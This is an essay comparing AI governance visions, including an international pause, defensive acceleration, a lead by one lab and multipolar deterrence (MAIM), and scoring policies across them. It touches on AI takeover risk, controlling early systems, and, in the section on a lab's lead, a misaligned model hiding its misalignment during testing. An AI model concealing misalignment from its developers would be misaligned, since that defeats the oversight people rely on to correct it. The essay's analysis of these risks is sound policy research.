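# AI governance measures that hold up under rival visions of how AI goes well

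## Four visions of AI going well, and what each needs

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, treaties, company rules and the institutions that enforce them. Much of it now concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically all intellectual work. Those who take the prospect seriously mostly agree that it could end very badly, but they disagree about what a good outcome looks like and how to get there. This disagreement affects even ordinary legislation. For example, a limit on chip exports to China looks sensible to someone who wants the United States to stay ahead, but possibly self-defeating to someone who hopes to sign a treaty with China.

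Most of the debate concerns four visions. Some people want an international pause, in which states agree to stop or slow the training of the most capable AI until somebody knows how to make it safe. Some want defensive acceleration, which means advancing protective technologies faster than threatening ones and keeping power dispersed. Others hope for a lead by one lab, in which a careful developer, perhaps backed by its government, stays ahead and uses that lead to work on safety. Others would settle for multipolar coexistence, in which several states or developers have comparable AI and keep one another in check.

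A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers produce it by training, a process in which computers adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights, including a thief, can run the model without repeating the training. An open-weight model is one whose developer posts the weights for anyone to download. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. Unlike weights, compute is not easy to copy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, points out in the *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and TSMC's machines for the job come only from the Dutch firm ASML. Many proposals start with the chips because their supply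 depends on so few companies. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else.

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail by some months. The hardware gap is much wider. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that month, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice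 as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. A leader therefore has a small margin to use for safety, and defenders have about the same few months before a comparable capability is free to download. A gap that a rival state can tolerate today may grow. A pause is easier to arrange with so few parties at the frontier, but the pace of progress makes it harder.

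Convergence Analysis, a research group, borrowed the military phrase "theory of victory" to describe an endgame paired with a strategy that could plausibly reach it. The endgame should be existential security, a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully. The risk has to be negligible because even a small steady risk compounds. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century is about 37%. An endgame should also preserve optionality, keeping later choices open instead of locking in whichever future arrives first. Several of the proposals below fall short of this standard, and some don't aim for it.

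The division into four visions is coarse. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues distinguish nine and rate them against three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. Misuse by terrorists or criminals is a fourth danger. Much of the disagreement between the camps is over how to rank these dangers.

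### An international pause

MIRI takes the starkest position, that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance largely by monitoring chips.

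Advocates of a halt fear misaligned AI most. A model's behaviour emerges from training, and developers can't reliably read its goals from its weights, let alone set them by hand. Advocates also worry about war, misuse and police-state surveillance, but they think humanity could probably survive those. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely. Advocates expect some support from people who don't worry about misalignment, because a halt would also hold off mass unemployment and a destabilising arms race.

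For a pause to work, the United States and China must both join. By the draft's estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a two-country pause without wider enforcement. The pause must also begin before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to police the running of models as well as their training. It must also account for better algorithms, which have historically cut the number of operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. Over five years that compounds to 243, so a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, though its authors concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

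This vision requires more of governments than any other. They would have to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres, put pressure on holdouts, and keep this up for decades if alignment proves hard. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet. The drawbacks they list are lost benefits from AI, some new opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and the end of the American lead.

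The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes slowing AI development rather than stopping it. In this scenario, subtitled "Plan A", a verified deal between the United States and China delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors offer the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of catastrophe. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he ranked loss of control over AI as his greatest fear, followed by concentration of power, world war, the loss of nearly all jobs, and misuse by weak actors.

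Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that an even slower pace carries its own risks. Arms agreements fall apart; New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty, expired in 2026. Each side might hide some hardware, perhaps 1.5% of existing chips on the project's estimate, and a secret programme on that scale could become dangerous after a decade or more. Ordinary technical progress also keeps making dangerous AI easier to build. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause at AI on the level of top human experts and quickly set vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment under heavy guard. MIRI doesn't trust that step, because it argues that early systems of this kind would have to be either aligned already or safely under control, and neither seems likely to it. This disagreement, more than any detail of the treaties,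 accounts for the difference between a pause of one decade and a pause of several.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, published the founding essay, "My techno-optimism", in late 2023. Fortune (2023) presented it as a reply to a manifesto of nearly the same name by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but made exceptions for a few dangerous kinds, above all superintelligent AI. He was also unhappy with how both enthusiasts and worriers proposed to save the world, and complained of plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained, a cryptocurrency outlet).

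In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expands the name as decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, and explains it by describing what happens when one part is missing. Without the defensive part, he argues, the world favours attackers, so either people live with a constant risk of catastrophe or someone poses as their protector and stays in power permanently. Without decentralization, everybody depends on a centre that may itself be the danger, and he gives the example of the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Without acceleration, the world misses out on enormous benefits, and whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead anyway.

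In this account, keeping power dispersed depends on defence being easy. Free societies and small communities can then look after themselves, whereas if defence is hard, people fight until the strongest rules. Buterin therefore fears concentrated power about as much as misaligned AI. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he connected the two, worrying that a small lead in AI might compound until the leader can take over.

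In practice this means open-source vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out without anyone having to order a lockdown. Air filters have already reduced transmission, pocket testers warn people when they breathe in the virus, and it's enough for about 60% of people to put on a mask when warned and stay home if they test positive.

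The vision works only if defence can win, and soon enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt both. Biological weapons may be cheaper to use than to stop. Even where defenders win in the long run, as they may with software, there will probably be a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has yet secured. Superintelligence might also make possible kinds of attack that no one has thought of, and a single failure of defence could be catastrophic. Convergence Analysis adds that private firms have little incentive to put defensive technology first, and that people are bad at predicting which inventions will turn out to be defensive.

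Buterin finds the timing objection the most compelling. If strong AI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years later, speeding up beneficial technologies won't be enough. He proposes two responses, both of which need governments. The first is legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and possibly for owners of equipment that a rogue AI hacks into, which would give all of them a reason to secure their systems. The second, which he would support only if liability seemed too weak, is a "soft pause", meaning the standing ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He wants it built into industrial hardware so that nobody can quietly exempt the military, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster. He calls both measures stopgaps because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what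 a supercomputer can do today. Public funding also has a role, because it is hard to build a business on an open-source vaccine that anyone may copy.

### A lead by one lab

The best-known case for staying ahead is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that superintelligence will confer decisive military power, so the United States has to reach it before the Chinese government does. A comfortable lead also leaves time for caution, since a country two years ahead can stop and fix an alignment problem, while one two months ahead probably can't. He expected the work to end up as a government project. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader plan the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his "entente", a coalition of democracies secures the chip supply chain, delays its adversaries' access to it, gains military superiority,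 and then offers a growing circle of countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Here a coalition holds the lead, but the plan still depends on a margin over rivals and a holder whom others have reason to trust.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei worry a good deal about power in the wrong hands. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, arrives at the lead from the side of misalignment, and with less enthusiasm. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the options by how much political will they require. (His Plan A is a category, into which the scenario of the same name fits fairly well.)

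| Plan in Greenblatt | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | States, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Hardly any lead |
| E | Almost nobody | None; the task is to build political will |

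Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but he still concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. Under Plan C, the leading company uses the months it has to make its systems just trustworthy enough to take over further safety research. He grants that this handover might be "janky".

For that to work, the company must have a real lead and protect its weights from theft, since a rival who copies them catches up at once. It must also be willing to use up its lead while competitors are closing in and investors are watching. Finally, a lead of months must be long enough, and Kokotajlo thinks it almost certainly isn't. A misaligned system that understands its situation has reason to hide its misalignment, so developers can't just test, fix and move on. If they have to halt and restart several times on the way to superintelligence, the delays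 will add up to more than any lead they could have.

The winner must also decide what to do next. Scher and colleagues point out that control of an aligned superintelligence might rest with between one and ten people. Convergence Analysis cites a precedent from 1945, when Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its brief nuclear monopoly to force all other countries to disarm, by war if necessary. Albert Einstein also considered that policy but rejected it because he thought even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins. The parallel is loose, since nuclear weapons can't escape their makers' control as AI might, but it does show that a plan for gaining a lead must also cover how to use it.

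Versions of this vision differ widely in what they need from governments. Amodei's entente calls for export controls and an alliance. Plan C can work with very little government support beyond help guarding the weights, because its success depends mainly on the company's own staff and managers.

### Multipolar coexistence

In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, assume that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that the rival could control. Such a system might give its owner a "strategic monopoly on power". They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first covertly, for example with cyberattacks,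 and as a last resort by striking data centres. Because each state can foresee this, none makes the attempt. To keep the stand-off stable, the three authors want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, place AI facilities far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

The main fears in this vision are war and monopoly, followed closely by misuse. Threats don't reliably deter terrorists, who may have no data centre to lose, so this vision also needs nonproliferation, with all the powers keeping track of high-end chips. Each power has an interest in its rivals doing this, much as the United States has an interest in Russia knowing where its own fissile material is.

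The scheme works only if spies can tell how far a rival has got, sabotage would succeed without starting a war, and leaders behave rationally under pressure. Convergence Analysis denies that nuclear deterrence ever delivered existential security, because it too depends on leaders behaving rationally. The speed-up in AI research also makes it harder to track a rival's progress in time, since a rival that goes from worrying to out of reach in a few months leaves little time to notice and decide what to do.

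Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke describe a less menacing kind of coexistence, which they call Cooperative Development. In this vision, national and international rules give trustworthy developers an advantage, and these developers' aligned systems, controlled by many parties, jointly guard against misaligned or misused ones. The three authors judge Cooperative Development easier to bring about and less risky in itself than either Strategic Advantage, in which the United States and its allies race to a dominant position, or a Global Moratorium. It requires governments to build on their existing regulators and safety institutes, and to fund defensive AI, which they had barely begun to do when the comparison appeared in 2024.

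Their comparison is useful mainly for showing what would change a reasonable person's mind. With plenty of time, cooperation is the best option however hard alignment is. With only a few years and fairly easy alignment, the case for a dominant leader gets stronger, because misuse and rivalry become the pressing dangers. If alignment is very hard and time is short, a moratorium is the only option left, since it no longer matters who builds an uncontrollable system. Much of what looks like a clash of values between the camps is a disagreement about how much time there is and how hard alignment will be.

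### Where the visions collide

The clearest conflict is between pausing AI development and keeping a lead in it. The leader stays ahead only by continuing to train models that others can't yet match, which a pause would forbid. Someone who believes that a careful American company is the best hope will think the draft treaty restrains the wrong party. Martin, Bullock and Katzke argue that a unilateral race, in turn, damages the cooperation that a moratorium would later need.

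Dispersal undoes a company's lead by helping its followers catch up. If a company that is six months ahead publishes its training methods, its followers save most of the time they would have spent working them out. Publishing its weights ends its lead in that model the same day. Kokotajlo counts this kind of catching up as a benefit, and expects research transparency and a ban on runaway AI progress to bring it about together without further effort. For someone carrying out Greenblatt's Plan C, it destroys the lead, which is the only resource the plan has.

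A lead and a balance of power can coexist for a while, provided the leader remains vulnerable. Under MAIM, a state may be somewhat ahead as long as its rivals can see its data centres and could disable them. Once the leader hides or hardens those data centres, its rivals can no longer credibly threaten them, and rivals who expect this have a reason to strike early. Secrecy and strong security, which help a state keep its lead, therefore provoke rivals when the aim is a balance of power. Delaney and colleagues conclude that widening the American lead over China looks less valuable to anyone who wants to preserve an international balance.

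Defensive acceleration conflicts less obviously with a pause and with MAIM. A pause relies on central bodies that monitor everyone's large computers, and Buterin distrusts central bodies. A world full of small, capable, independent actors is also harder to inspect than one with a handful of giant data centres. Good cyber-defence protects data centres as well as hospitals, so a state that defends itself very well may weaken the sabotage on which MAIM depends. The pause and MAIM are more compatible than one might expect, because both need rivals to know where the chips are, but they differ on whether those chips may go on training stronger models.

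### One vision as a step towards another

Few advocates stick to a single vision. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes *AI 2040* as essentially an arms control deal, but the plan also spreads AI across many companies and countries, as Buterin would like, and enforces the deal by letting each side disable the other's new compute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this enforcement mechanism a version of MAIM. Buterin keeps a pause as a fallback to gain time for defence. Even the MIRI draft allows the halt to end, possibly through a single AI project under global monitoring.

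Aschenbrenner also saw an American lead as a route to an agreement. Once far enough ahead, the United States could set terms, and China would accept limits on its computing. Buterin finds this risky because it could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power, and he would rather limit everyone equally. Kokotajlo now favours having the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks the United States would give up less this way than people assume, since much Chinese progress follows from American progress and would slow with it.

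The order matters because some moves are hard to reverse. Martin, Bullock and Katzke find that Cooperative Development can turn into either of its alternatives, while a country that has raced for dominance will struggle to convince others that it now wants a treaty. Ending a pause is also risky. If chip production continues while training stops, computing power accumulates, and whoever breaks the deal starts with far more of it than they would have had before. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines how this changes the risk. A faster runaway AI takeoff hardly makes matters worse for someone who already thinks one is 99% likely to kill everyone. But a slowdown that collapses could cause the takeoff it was meant to prevent, which matters much more to someone who puts the extinction risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to prevent any such takeoff.

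## How to test a measure against several visions, and what earlier tests found

Officials usually have to decide on specific measures, such as a bill on incident reporting or a budget request from a testing institute, while supporters of rival visions are still arguing. It would help them to know whether a measure is worth having whichever vision turns out to be right. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, has two simple tools for this, expected value and regret. Both start from a table that scores each measure under each vision.

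### A worked example

Three measures serve as examples here. Incident reporting requires AI companies to tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. A national project combines a country's leading AI work in one government-led effort. Open release allows developers to publish the weights of frontier models.

The scores below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. At most, their signs reflect what the four camps argue. A positive score means the measure helps people who pursue a given vision, a negative score means it hinders them, and zero means it makes no difference.

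| Measure | Pause | Defence | Lead | Coexistence | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +2 | +2 | +1 | +2 | 1.75 | 5 |
| National project | −3 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −1.25 | 8 |
| Open release | −4 | +4 | −3 | +3 | 0 | 9 |

A measure's expected value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by a credence, which is how likely someone thinks it is that a given vision is the right one to pursue. A person with no favourite gives each vision 25%, so the expected value is the average of the measure's row. By that average, incident reporting scores well above the other measures.

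A measure's regret under a vision is the gap between what it yields and what the best available measure would have yielded. The best scores in the four columns are +2, +4, +6 and +3. Incident reporting has its largest regret, 5, under the lead vision, where it yields +1 and the national project yields +6. The national project has its largest regret, 8, under defence, where it yields −4 and open release yields +4. Open release has its largest regret, 9, under lead, where it yields −3 against the national project's +6. A cautious person picks the measure whose largest regret is smallest, which is again incident reporting. By this rule, even doing nothing, with a largest regret of 6, ranks above the national project and open release.

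Few people are neutral between the visions, though, and someone who believes in the lead vision may object that the average gives equal weight to three visions they think are wrong. Let p be the credence in the lead vision, and split the rest evenly among the other three. Incident reporting scores 1 under the lead vision and averages 2 under the others, so its expected score is p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p. The national project scores 6 under the lead vision and averages −11/3 under the others, so its expected score is 6p − (11/3)(1 − p). The two are equal at a threshold credence of 17/32, or about 53%. The national project has the higher expected score above that threshold, and incident reporting does below it.

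By the same method, open release overtakes incident reporting only when credence in defence passes 60%. Someone who divides their credence equally between defence and coexistence, and the remainder equally between pause and lead, needs to put about 77% on the first two combined before open release scores higher. This threshold is higher because incident reporting does nearly as well as open release under coexistence, so credence in coexistence adds little to the case for open release.

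### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The scores have no common unit. A +6 under the lead vision might stand for a better chance of keeping a hostile government from dominating the world, and a +2 under the pause for a better chance that humanity survives. People disagree about how to trade these off, and the choice of scale can change which measure ranks higher. If an advocate of the lead vision thinks twice as much is at stake there and doubles every score in that column, the national project overtakes incident reporting when credence in the lead vision reaches about 36%. If the advocate multiplies the column by more than 3.4, the project wins even with equal credence in all four visions. Regret has the same weakness, since it compares gaps in one column with gaps in another.

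The signs are more reliable, because stretching or shrinking a column's scores never turns a plus into a minus. Incident reporting has a plus in every column, so in this example it beats doing nothing however the columns are scaled and whatever credence each vision gets. Calling a measure robust is therefore mostly a claim about signs, which people can debate without first agreeing on the sizes.

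A measure's regret also depends on which other measures are on the list. Without the national project, incident reporting's +1 would be the best score under the lead vision, and its largest regret would fall from 5 to 2. An analyst can therefore make a favourite measure look safe by leaving out a bold alternative.

Governments can also adopt several measures at once. If scores added up, incident reporting and open release together would average 1.75, the same as incident reporting alone, but the package would do harm under two visions. Scores often don't add up, because one measure can depend on another. In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, advises governments not to pick single items from its list of twenty policies. For example, a jointly governed European AI laboratory would need other items on the list to supply its computing. The laboratory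 and those items can't be scored separately, because each is worth more if the other goes ahead.

The hardest problem is that a measure can change which visions remain feasible. Suppose a national project alarmed rival states so badly that a treaty became hopeless, and credence in the lead vision rose from 25% to 60% as a result. The project's expected value would rise to about 2.1, above the 1.75 that incident reporting had at the start, but only because the project had made the alternatives less feasible. Someone who had hoped for a pause should count that against the project. The same error can also lead people to undervalue a measure. Research on verification looks pointless to anyone who thinks a treaty is impossible, but a treaty looks impossible partly because nobody can yet verify compliance.

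### Varying the world or varying the aim

Several groups have tested AI policies in roughly this way since 2022. Most used scenario planning, in which analysts describe several ways events might unfold and ask how a policy would fare in each. They judge the policy by the same aim in every scenario, so it can hold up across scenarios without holding up across visions. A farmer can test a crop against a wet year and a dry one, but the results won't persuade a neighbour who wants the field to become a wood. Confusingly, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, speak of incompatible "visions of the security landscape" when they mean different forecasts.

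CFG ran one of the more systematic tests. It used five scenarios:

- AI progress slows down.
- A few firms come to dominate.
- The United States and China race.
- An incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads to international cooperation.
- AI systems automate their own development.

Evaluators judged more than forty policy options on urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also said how confident they were in recommending each option, and each chose a top ten. CFG kept twenty options that performed well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. These options include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, AI-powered cyber-defence, and research on AI safety.

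CFG also flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios. This is a sensible precaution, because a good average can hide a disastrous result in one scenario. The extra weight for votes is more questionable, because it counts evaluators' general enthusiasm for an idea alongside its robustness. CFG's aim was the same throughout, to find policies that strengthen Europe's strategic position in every scenario.

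Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, state their fixed aim more openly. Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman define success as stronger American security, broadly shared prosperity and democratic values, along with lasting advantages over China. They then ask whether AI progress will reach superintelligence or level off for an extended period, whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

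Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to choose the world they think most likely, test each proposal against it, and then hedge by finding out which policies work in several worlds, which ones a government could reverse, and which would do damage if the first guess was wrong. Computing power, scientific research, energy, talent and alliances are useful in most of the eight worlds. Export controls are less dependable. If superintelligence is within reach, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls as far as they can be enforced. If progress levels off, copying is easy and China is racing, they expect controls to help less, and in extreme cases controls might backfire.

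They acknowledge that policy helps decide which future arrives, since export controls themselves make copying harder. They also suggest that their matrix often shows whether people really disagree about policy or only about the future they assume, which is less convincing because people can also disagree about aims. A supporter of MIRI's treaty and a supporter of an American lead could both expect superintelligence to arrive soon, copying to be hard and China to race, and still want opposite things.

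A few exercises did vary the strategy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing strategy documents and set out six archetypal strategies. They then proposed several "no-regret steps" that could serve as a foundation for a comprehensive strategy. This is partway to a test across visions, but all six strategies are meant to inform an American national strategy, so steps that suit them might still look bad to someone who wants a balance between several powers.

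An older survey had a more suitable design. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the distant future. It got 107 replies. Respondents described their own "theory of victory" for dealing with the risks of AI and said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals. Because the same people answered both questions, researchers could use the answers to check whether people with different plans favour the same goals. The questions are public, but Rethink Priorities offered a summary of the results only on request. The respondents also came from one school of thought, and they answered before ChatGPT turned AI into a mainstream political subject.

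The most direct test across visions comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Delaney and colleagues compared policy objectives under their nine visions. They found that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of them, while a longer American lead over China is not. They trace disagreements between visions to a few empirical questions, including how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states. Their ratings of the visions are subjective, as they acknowledge, and reflect the careful judgement of four researchers at one institute.

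The scores in the table are invented, but visions also conflict in real debates. Commenting on Convergence Analysis's essay *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, one reader wrote that many steps towards defensive acceleration are "actively counter-productive" for anyone hoping to build an "AI Leviathan", roughly a single AI system strong enough to keep order. The reader wanted people to give up on defensive acceleration until technology shifted substantially in favour of defence. In the table, this conflict would appear as a large plus in one column and a minus in another.

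A thorough test would vary both the scenario and the vision. In its notes on the same essay, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says that a theory of victory should itself hold up across a range of scenarios. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, by Martin, Bullock and Katzke, compares three whole strategies this way. Testing individual measures would take far more judgements, since even nine measures, four visions and five scenarios would require 180 scores.

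### Two "robust" items that some visions reject

Special Compute Zones are among CFG's most urgent recommendations. In these zones, companies could build AI data centres under streamlined rules, preferably on sites that already have a strong grid connection, such as old coal plants. Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing, and permits can take more than four years. CFG considers the zones critical in an arms race or if AI automates its own research, essential if a few firms dominate, and useful even if progress slows. If countries cooperate, the zones matter because Europe could host secure infrastructure for verification.

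Supporters of coexistence have reason to agree, because the zones could give another power some capacity of its own. So do people who want AI dispersed, though they might prefer many small sites to a few enormous ones. Someone betting on a careful American company gains little. For supporters of a pause, more large data centres mean more chips for inspectors to track and a larger stock of computing power that becomes dangerous if the pause collapses. CFG's cooperation scenario allows for a pause in development, but CFG asks what computing would do for Europe in that scenario, while a supporter of a pause would ask whether more computing makes the pause harder to reach or keep. The jointly governed laboratory, also on CFG's list, would have "frontier-scale compute" to train Europe's own models, and a strict cap on training could forbid that training.

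The second item is a longer American lead. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, responded with 23 recommendations for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. IFP wanted near-term policies that met five criteria:

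- They should focus on serious and irreversible harms.
- They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They should be worthwhile even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
- They shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- They shouldn't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The third criterion, the closest to what people usually mean by "low-regret", protects against being wrong about the danger but not about the aim. Seven of the 23 recommendations would extend the American lead over China. The blog version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, estimates that lead at about eight months and suggests it could grow to more than two years. The recommendations would extend it through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, measures to stop Chinese companies training models on the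 outputs of American ones, better protection of weights, and more American data centres. The extra time would help the United States manage the risks and build up its defences, and the lead would give it leverage in negotiations.

The measure gives supporters of the lead vision nearly everything they want. A widening lead threatens the coexistence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, because it may provoke rivals to strike early. Some supporters of a pause will accept the argument about leverage, while others will expect China to refuse talks with a country that is trying to get further ahead.

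The heading "extend the lead" also covers quite different measures. One is protecting weights from theft, and Delaney and colleagues found developer cybersecurity desirable under nearly every vision. Another is building large new data centres, which lacks such general support. The 23 recommendations also include six on verification technology, which a pause would depend on. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. Fist and colleagues could fairly describe their package as a hedge, with some items for staying ahead and others for making a deal. A package like this can be robust even though several of its items aren't, but the hedge works only if the effort to stay ahead doesn't undermine the deal.

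### Radical optionality

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 468* (2026), that these recommendations would also give countries, especially the United States, more options. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (not the Justin Bullock who compared strategies with Martin and Katzke) base their approach in *Radical Optionality* (2026) on this idea. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI now while building the ability to regulate it competently later.

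Their argument has four premises. AI might bring about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to handle them. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight. And the institutions for that oversight take years to build, so a government that waits until the need is obvious will be too late.

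Governments should therefore gather information through reporting rules and whistleblower protections, test models, help secure weights, and hire far more experts. They should also keep rules easy to change. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have quickly updated the bill's definition of a covered model, while the legislature would have had to pass another bill.

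CFG gives a Dutch example of what can go wrong when expertise is lacking. At the government's request, its scientific council spent three and a half years studying AI and public values. The 500-page report came out three weeks before ChatGPT and didn't mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

Winter and Bullock also oppose giving up options. A 2025 bill in Congress included a provision to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so the ban would have been hard to undo, and federal rules might never have replaced the state rules it blocked.

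"Radical" refers to how much they would spend. Even if a policy has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they argue, a 5% chance of improving such a transition justifies the money many times over. A 5% chance pays off in expectation whenever the benefit is more than twenty times the cost. This reasoning works for policies whose worst outcome is wasted money. If the policy also has a 5% chance of doing equal harm, the expected benefit disappears, however large the stakes are. The case for spending freely therefore depends on showing that a measure has no serious downside.

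Unlike most of the scenario exercises, this approach comes with an explicit claim that it suits rival visions. If Aschenbrenner is right that the US government will one day rush into a national project, it will do better with informed staff and flexible rules in place. If people would prefer Buterin's decentralised world, they are more likely to get it if governments have alternatives to an emergency takeover. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier AI is a bad idea with no realistic chance of becoming law soon, but they tell its supporters to back capacity-building in the meantime. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) accepts that people who are confident in strict regulation will think the approach doesn't go far enough, though he expects them to prefer it to the status quo.

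Supporters of a pause think that reply leaves out timing. An option is worth keeping only while someone can still use it, and in their view a halt has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system. Several years of well-funded preparation could take up all the time available. Supporters of a pause can therefore consistently support every item on the list and still reject the advice to hold off on regulation.

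The opposite worry is that regulators will overuse new capacity. Winter and Bullock raise this objection to their own proposals, writing that regulators with hammers might "hallucinate nails", and concede that they can't rule it out. They answer that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that most of their proposals produce knowledge and staff, with little direct power over anyone. They add that a government without expertise may still regulate once a crisis comes, and do it badly.

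They leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger of political abuse, which the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic illustrates. In their view, the government was using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for a lawful position in a contract negotiation. In a real emergency, though, people might want the government to have those powers.

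The reply is persuasive for a testing laboratory or protection for whistleblowers, since a safety evaluation is hard to use for oppression. It is weaker for flexible definitions, which could let an agency extend its own authority. In the United States, the proposed safeguard also includes oversight by the White House, which would not help if the White House were the source of the abuse. A reader of Bullock's article thought it would be very hard to build up independent expertise at the Federal Trade Commission after the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president can remove its members at will. People who fear concentrated power, as many supporters of defensive acceleration do, have good reason to ask who controls the new capacity before they vote to fund it.

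Another reader pointed out that somebody eventually has to decide when to use the option. Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. This moves the argument to an earlier and calmer moment, but the camps still disagree about which events should count as a warning.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People can support the same measure for contradictory reasons. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people in a legal dispute often agree on the result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. For example, two judges might both rule for a tenant because the landlord gave too little notice, even though one cares most about property and the other about equality.

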